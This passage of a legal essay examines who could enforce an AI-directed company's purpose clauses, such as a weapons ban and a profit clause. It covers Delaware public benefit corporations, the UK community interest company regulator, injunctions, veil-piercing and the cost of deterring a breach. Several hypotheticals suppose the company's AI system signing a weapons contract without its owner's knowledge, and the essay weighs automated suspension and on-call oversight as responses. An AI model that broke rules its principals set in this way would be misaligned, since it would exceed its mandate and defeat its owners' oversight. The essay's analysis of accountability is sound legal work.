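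Courts make an exception when the wrongdoers control the company, and allow a member to bring a derivative claim, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Here the only member is again the holding company, which has the standing, the logs and the money to sue but would also be the defendant. As sole member, it can probably also approve its own breach afterwards, at least while the company can pay its debts, and that would end the claim.

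The people the clause is meant to benefit have no claim under the articles. In *Eley v Positive Government Security Life Assurance* (1876), a company's articles named Eley as its solicitor. When the company stopped using him, he sued and lost, because articles do not give rights to outsiders. If Brensing's profit clause named a research institute as the recipient of €200,000, the institute would be in the same position. The founder can solve this by having the company promise the institute the money in a separate contract. The institute could then sue for it like any other creditor.

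Creditors can sue for what the company owes them, but not over how it earns its money. A lender can protect itself by writing the weapons ban into the loan agreement, so that a breach lets it demand early repayment. If the company becomes insolvent, an independent liquidator takes over from the holding company and decides whether to bring the company's claim against the holding company. However, the liquidator works for the creditors, who lost nothing from a profitable weapons contract, and there may be no money left to pay for a case.

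Public officials are unlikely to enforce the clause. The registrar can strike off a company that fails to file its documents, but does not check whether companies follow their articles. A prosecutor can act only on a crime, and breaking a private company's own rules is not one, although selling military software without a required export licence would be. Brensing expects the operating company to count as a "high-risk" system under the EU AI Act, which would involve another authority. That is doubtful, because the Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. Even if Brensing is right, that authority would enforce the Act rather than the articles.

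### Shareholders' suits in Delaware

A founder can give an outsider standing to enforce the clause by giving it a share. Delaware's public benefit corporations, though run by people rather than AI, offer the best evidence of what such a shareholder could achieve, because the statute itself imposes a purpose on their directors.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires each such corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get.

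Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In the earlier example of a veto share, the holding company had 100 shares and the charity had one share with 50 votes. If the software company were a Delaware one, the charity could block an amendment but could not sue over the balance, because one share out of 101 is just under 1%. It would need three shares to meet the threshold.

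The statute also protects the directors. They owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, owes those students no such duty. Directors making a decision that involves the balance meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, so a stockholder who won such a case might get a court order but no money.

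A reasonable argument for this protection is that nearly every business decision favours one of the three interests over another, and few people would agree to be directors if any stockholder could sue over each decision.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) that no court had ruled directly on public benefit corporations between 2013, when the form was created, and July 2026. The first direct ruling, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), concerned MPower.

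In January 2025 MPower urgently needed cash to meet the conditions of its debts. Two investment funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered more money in return for the right to convert that debt into shares at $2.25 each. A 2021 funding round had valued the shares at $15.50. The conversion would raise the funds' holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. MPower never held one, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal.

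Stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued the committee and the funds. They easily met the ownership threshold, but their complaint was about the dilution of their shares and the committee's search for a better offer, not about the students. Judge Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again.

The board of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders when it sells control of the company. Cook held that this requirement cannot bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, who must consider other interests. He left open whether courts should still examine such a sale more strictly than an ordinary business decision, because the statutory protection decided the case. The stockholders accepted that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they had to allege facts about all three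 interests, but their complaint covered only the price. They later argued that the committee had not balanced anything, but they had never used their right to demand the company's records. The deal was also not so one-sided that no sensible person would approve it, since MPower received the money it needed.

Stockholders have not yet tested a claim that a company neglected its public benefit. They would have a better case than these plaintiffs did if they first obtained the minutes and found that the directors had never discussed the students. Even so, the ruling suggests that a broad duty helps directors more than claimants. The stockholders had to allege facts against the committee, which did not have to show that it had balanced any interests.

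If the software company were AI-directed, the woman who controls the holding company would have to be a director of the software company herself, because Delaware requires directors to be human. If the AI system accepted the weapons contract without telling her, she would have made no decision that the statute could protect. A stockholder would have to argue that she failed to supervise the system, and Delaware courts usually require proof of bad faith for that. The stockholder would do better to rely on a plain weapons ban in the charter. A ban involves no balancing, and an owner of a single share can ask a court to stop an act beyond the company's powers.

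A majority can also remove the purpose altogether. Delaware originally required two thirds of the votes for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. It also gave stockholders who objected to a change of status appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair price that the company had to pay for their shares. Both rules were in section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). A 2020 reform repealed them, and in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) the section deals only with nonprofit corporations. An ordinary majority of the shares is now enough, unless the charter requires more.

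The same reform extended the ownership threshold to every action to enforce the balancing requirement. Under the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), the threshold applied only to suits on the company's behalf. Easier exit probably made companies more willing to adopt the form, and its use has grown. But it also lets a majority owner who expects a lawsuit over the public benefit vote to abandon the form. A founder who uses the form should write the two-thirds rule back into the charter.

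### The community interest company and its regulator

A public regulator approves each UK community interest company (CIC) when it registers, and anyone can complain to the regulator, so enforcement of the company's purpose does not depend on shareholders.

The CIC has an asset lock, so it can sell its assets only at full value unless it transfers them to another body with a similar lock or uses them for the community. Dividends to shareholders cannot exceed 35% of distributable profits. The company needs the regulator's consent to change its objects, and it cannot drop the lock by becoming an ordinary company again. If the founder had made the weapons ban part of the objects, the holding company could not have deleted it without that consent.

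The regulator's powers would be well suited to dealing with an AI-directed company. It can investigate the company, appoint and remove directors, and appoint a manager, who could take control of the business from the AI system. It can also sue in the company's name, so a director who controls the company cannot prevent a claim against itself. It can order the company's property to be transferred to an Official Property Holder, a member of the regulator's staff who keeps the property safe.

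In practice, the regulator does not use these powers. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies (2025) reported 37,081 companies on the register at the end of March 2025, 36 new complaints over the year and no formal investigations. *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (Preston, 2026) reports the same for earlier years. The regulator is also the chief executive of Companies House, the UK company registry, and has nine part-time colleagues for this work. The office spent £380,212 in the year, or about £10 per company, while the Charity Commission, which supervises charities in England and Wales, has about £220 per charity.

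Companies that volunteer for an asset lock may rarely misbehave, and approval at registration may keep out the worst. None of the 36 complaints concerned a transfer of assets. However, Preston reports that the Fundraising Regulator, which has a narrower job, received 73 complaints about these companies in the year to August 2025. He concludes that few people know the CIC regulator exists. Other authorities have prosecuted one company and the directors of another for collecting money in the street without a licence, but those cases enforced licensing law, not the companies' purposes. The Fundraising Regulator has formed a coalition of enforcement bodies to deal with unlicensed street collections.

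The government plans to merge the regulator into Companies House. It says this will remove duplication, but it has not explained who would investigate complaints afterwards.

Brensing's company would probably not qualify as a CIC, because the rules exclude most political campaigning from what counts as a benefit to the community. A founder who dropped the advocacy clause could register one, and its regulator would have the right powers. But at £10 a year, the regulator could hardly inspect the logs of an AI system that signs 2,000 contracts a month.

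### Taking away the charter

The oldest sanction for a company that exceeded its purpose was dissolution. Kaja argues that royal charters treated purpose as a limit on what a company could do, and that the Crown enforced it through *quo warranto* and *scire facias*. *Quo warranto* required a corporation to show by what right it used its powers, while *scire facias* required the holder of a royal grant to show why a court should not cancel the grant. Kaja thinks modern scholars have concentrated too much on the ultra vires doctrine and overlooked these proceedings.

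He is right that revocation solved the problem of standing, because the Crown did not need a shareholder's permission to act. But his main case study is the Massachusetts Bay Company, and one revocation is weak evidence of regular enforcement. Kings also used these proceedings against their opponents. Charles II obtained a judgment of forfeiture against the City of London in 1683, mainly to control a hostile city government, and Parliament reversed it in 1690.

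Modern courts are reluctant to close an organisation over its managers' misconduct. In 2020 New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit that campaigns for gun rights, because its executives had spent its money on themselves. In 2022 the judge rejected dissolution, partly because it would punish members who had done nothing wrong. The rest of the case continued, and in 2024 a jury found that the former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, owed the association more than $4 million.

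A company with one owner and no staff has no innocent members to protect, so a judge might be more willing to dissolve it. But the owner could have the same AI model running a new company within days, with the same instructions and the old company's customer list. Dissolution would hurt her only if she also lost the assets. Brensing's rule that the remaining assets go to the stated purposes would help, provided somebody other than the holding company distributed them.

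### What a court could order

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, fits a prohibition best. A judge can grant a temporary one within a day or two, sometimes without hearing the other side, but the claimant usually has to promise to compensate the company if the injunction turns out to be unjustified. If the weapons contract would earn the company €300,000, a small charity that holds a share in the company might not risk making that promise. The founder could cover the risk with a fund reserved for the charity's legal costs. The court also has to grant the injunction before the AI system commits the company to the contract.

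Compensation is a weak remedy for a profitable breach, because the company has no loss to recover. It works better for breaches of the profit clause. If the holding company took €100,000 as a fee for supervision it never provided, the company has lost €100,000 and can in principle recover it. Courts can also make a director hand over a profit it gained through disloyalty, even if the company lost nothing.

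Removing the director has less effect than it would in an ordinary company. Members can normally dismiss a director by a simple majority, but here the director is the holding company, which would not vote to dismiss itself. Even if a court or regulator replaced the director, the AI system would keep running the business until the new director changed its instructions or withdrew its access. An order removing the director should therefore also transfer control of the electronic signature, the bank account and the model's account with its developer.

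### Who pulls the exit triggers

Brensing's exit triggers could work faster than any court. But by default the holding company decides whether to use them, and an immediate suspension would cost it revenue and leave it to run the business itself.

Speed matters because the AI system keeps acting in the meantime. At 2,000 contracts a month, it would sign about 175 more between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. If the woman reads her alerts only on working days, "immediate" suspension could take the whole weekend.

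Software could suspend the system within seconds when the other party to a contract matches a name on the list of arms manufacturers. It would also make mistakes, for instance when a bicycle maker has a similar name to a weapons firm. With annual revenue of €1 million, the company loses about €2,700 in revenue for each lost day. The software should therefore withdraw only the system's power to sign contracts and make payments, so that existing customers still get support. An independent person could then have 48 hours to confirm or lift the suspension.

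That person should also be able to suspend the system without waiting for an alert or for the holding company's agreement. The auditor is one candidate, but an auditor who comes once a year would need a deputy who is on call, including at weekends. The founder would have to pay for this service and protect the person from being sued over an honest mistake, because otherwise their safest choice would always be to do nothing.

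### When a breach pays

Even a claimant with standing and a good case may not deter the owner. A sanction deters the owner financially only if the chance of detection multiplied by her loss exceeds her gain.

Suppose the weapons contract brings in €300,000 after costs, and the owner takes this out of the company as fees, leaving €100,000 in the company. There is a 30% chance that somebody detects the breach and enforces the clause. Limited liability caps her loss at the company's assets, so her expected loss is 0.3 × €100,000 = €30,000, a tenth of the gain. Better auditing alone would not deter her, because even if detection were certain, she would lose €100,000 and keep €300,000.

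The 30% also has to include the chance that someone can sue. If the auditor finds 60% of breaches and a claimant successfully sues over half of those, the combined chance is 30%. In Brensing's structure, only the holding company can sue, so the combined chance is close to zero however good the auditor is.

The table compares some ways to change the result. It assumes that the owner loses everything it has at stake if a claim succeeds, an assumption that favors the claimant.

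| Arrangement | Most the owner can lose | Expected loss at 30% | Compared with the €300,000 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's assets only | €100,000 | €30,000 | Breach pays |
| Liability insurance with a €20,000 excess | €20,000 | €6,000 | Breach pays |
| Personal liability, owner has €500,000 of her own | €600,000 | €180,000 | Breach pays |
| Bond of €1 million from the owner's money | €1,100,000 | €330,000 | Breach does not pay |

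Armour and Eidenmüller recommend insurance because it helps the people a company injures. But it can weaken deterrence, because the insurer pays most of the claim. Insurers respond by raising premiums, carrying out inspections and refusing to cover deliberate breaches. If the insurer refuses to pay, the owner returns to the position described in the first row of the table, and the victims may go unpaid. Insurance therefore suits software failures better than a decision to ignore the purpose clause.

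A bond is money that the owner deposits with an independent party and forfeits if the company breaks the clause. It works because it is held outside the company and she cannot withdraw it. But at 4% interest, tying up €1 million costs €40,000 a year, which few founders of a small software company could afford. Better detection would allow a smaller bond. If the chance of detection and enforcement rose to 90%, a total loss of just over €333,000 would be enough, so the bond could be about €235,000. The contract should name an arbitrator to decide whether the clause has been broken. A Cypriot lawyer should also check the amount, because a court might reduce an agreed penalty to what it considers reasonable compensation.

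Personal liability can also deter people through penalties that the expected-loss calculation doesn't include. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out that company law has always relied on people behind the company who can face claims, disqualification or prison, and that regulators would have to rethink these sanctions if no individual were responsible. A wealthy owner might accept an expected loss of €180,000 but not a criminal record. However, a breach can lead to a criminal record only if a law makes it a crime, and no such law covers private purpose clauses.

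The calculation assumes that the owner chooses to breach the ban. If the AI system breaks it without her knowledge, the same figures show how much it is worth spending to prevent that. An owner who expects to lose €30,000 has no financial reason to spend €50,000 on contract controls, even if they worked perfectly.

### Whether liability reaches the holding company

Brensing responds to the cap by arguing that courts can pierce the corporate veil and hold those higher in the holding structure liable. He says the doctrine applies "with particular force" where someone deliberately built the harmful company to limit exposure, and he describes it as established EU company law but cites no case. In disputes about ordinary debts and damages, veil-piercing is mainly a matter of national law, and the English decisions that Cypriot courts are likely to consult weigh against his argument.

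The starting point is *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), in which a bootmaker had turned his business into a company and its creditors could not make him pay when it failed. Watson quotes Lord Macnaghten's explanation that the company is "a different person altogether" from the people who formed it.

*Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) is closer to Brensing's claim. Cape, an English group, had sold asbestos in the United States through subsidiaries. Injured workers won judgments there against the parent and tried to enforce them in England. The Court of Appeal refused to treat the group as one company. It accepted that Cape may have arranged its business so that any future liability would fall on a subsidiary, and held that company law allows this. On that reasoning, a founder who sets up an operating company to limit her liability is using the law as intended.

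In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption limited the doctrine to cases where someone deliberately evades an existing legal obligation by putting a company they control in the way. His examples included *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), where a man used a company to take customers he had promised not to take from his former employer. The woman in the Cyprus example has made no such promise. Her two companies are on a public register and she openly describes what they are for, which makes evasion harder to prove. If she had personally promised a charity not to sell to weapons makers, then sold to them through the company, the charity could rely on *Gilford*, but it could also sue her directly on the promise.

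American courts are more willing to pierce the veil, and some count it against the owner if a company never had enough money for the risks it took. Robert Thompson, a law professor, studied about 1,600 reported US cases in 1991 and found that courts had pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them. That figure overstates a typical claimant's chances, because people with hopeless claims rarely go to trial, and it is little guide to what a Cypriot judge would do.

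A claim that the holding company was itself careless is more promising. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued a British parent company over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed because a parent can owe a duty of its own if it takes a sufficient part in running the harmful activity. Brensing's holding company is the only director, monitors the AI system and can veto anything it does, so it would struggle to deny involvement. Such a claim works best for injury or damage to property. It is much harder for customers who have only lost money, and it does not help someone who objects to the weapons contract but was not harmed by it.

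All these claims also give a remedy only against the holding company. If it is a shell with €1,000, a successful claimant still has to pursue the woman behind it, and *Holland* makes it difficult to treat her as a director of the operating company.

Legislatures can change this rule. EU competition law presumes that a parent which owns all of a subsidiary controls its conduct, and the European Commission can fine both. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the EU's highest court confirmed the presumption. A similar rule for AI-directed companies would let victims collect from the holding company without proving abuse. It would still have to require the holding company to carry a minimum of capital or insurance, or founders would use an empty one.

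Without such a rule, the founder can contractually accept the upward liability that Brensing describes. She could personally guarantee the company's debts to people it injures, up to a stated amount, and promise a named charity a fixed sum if the company breaks the weapons ban. The charity would then have standing to sue under its own contract, without piercing the corporate veil. A bank should back both promises, since she may have spent her money by the time anyone makes a claim.
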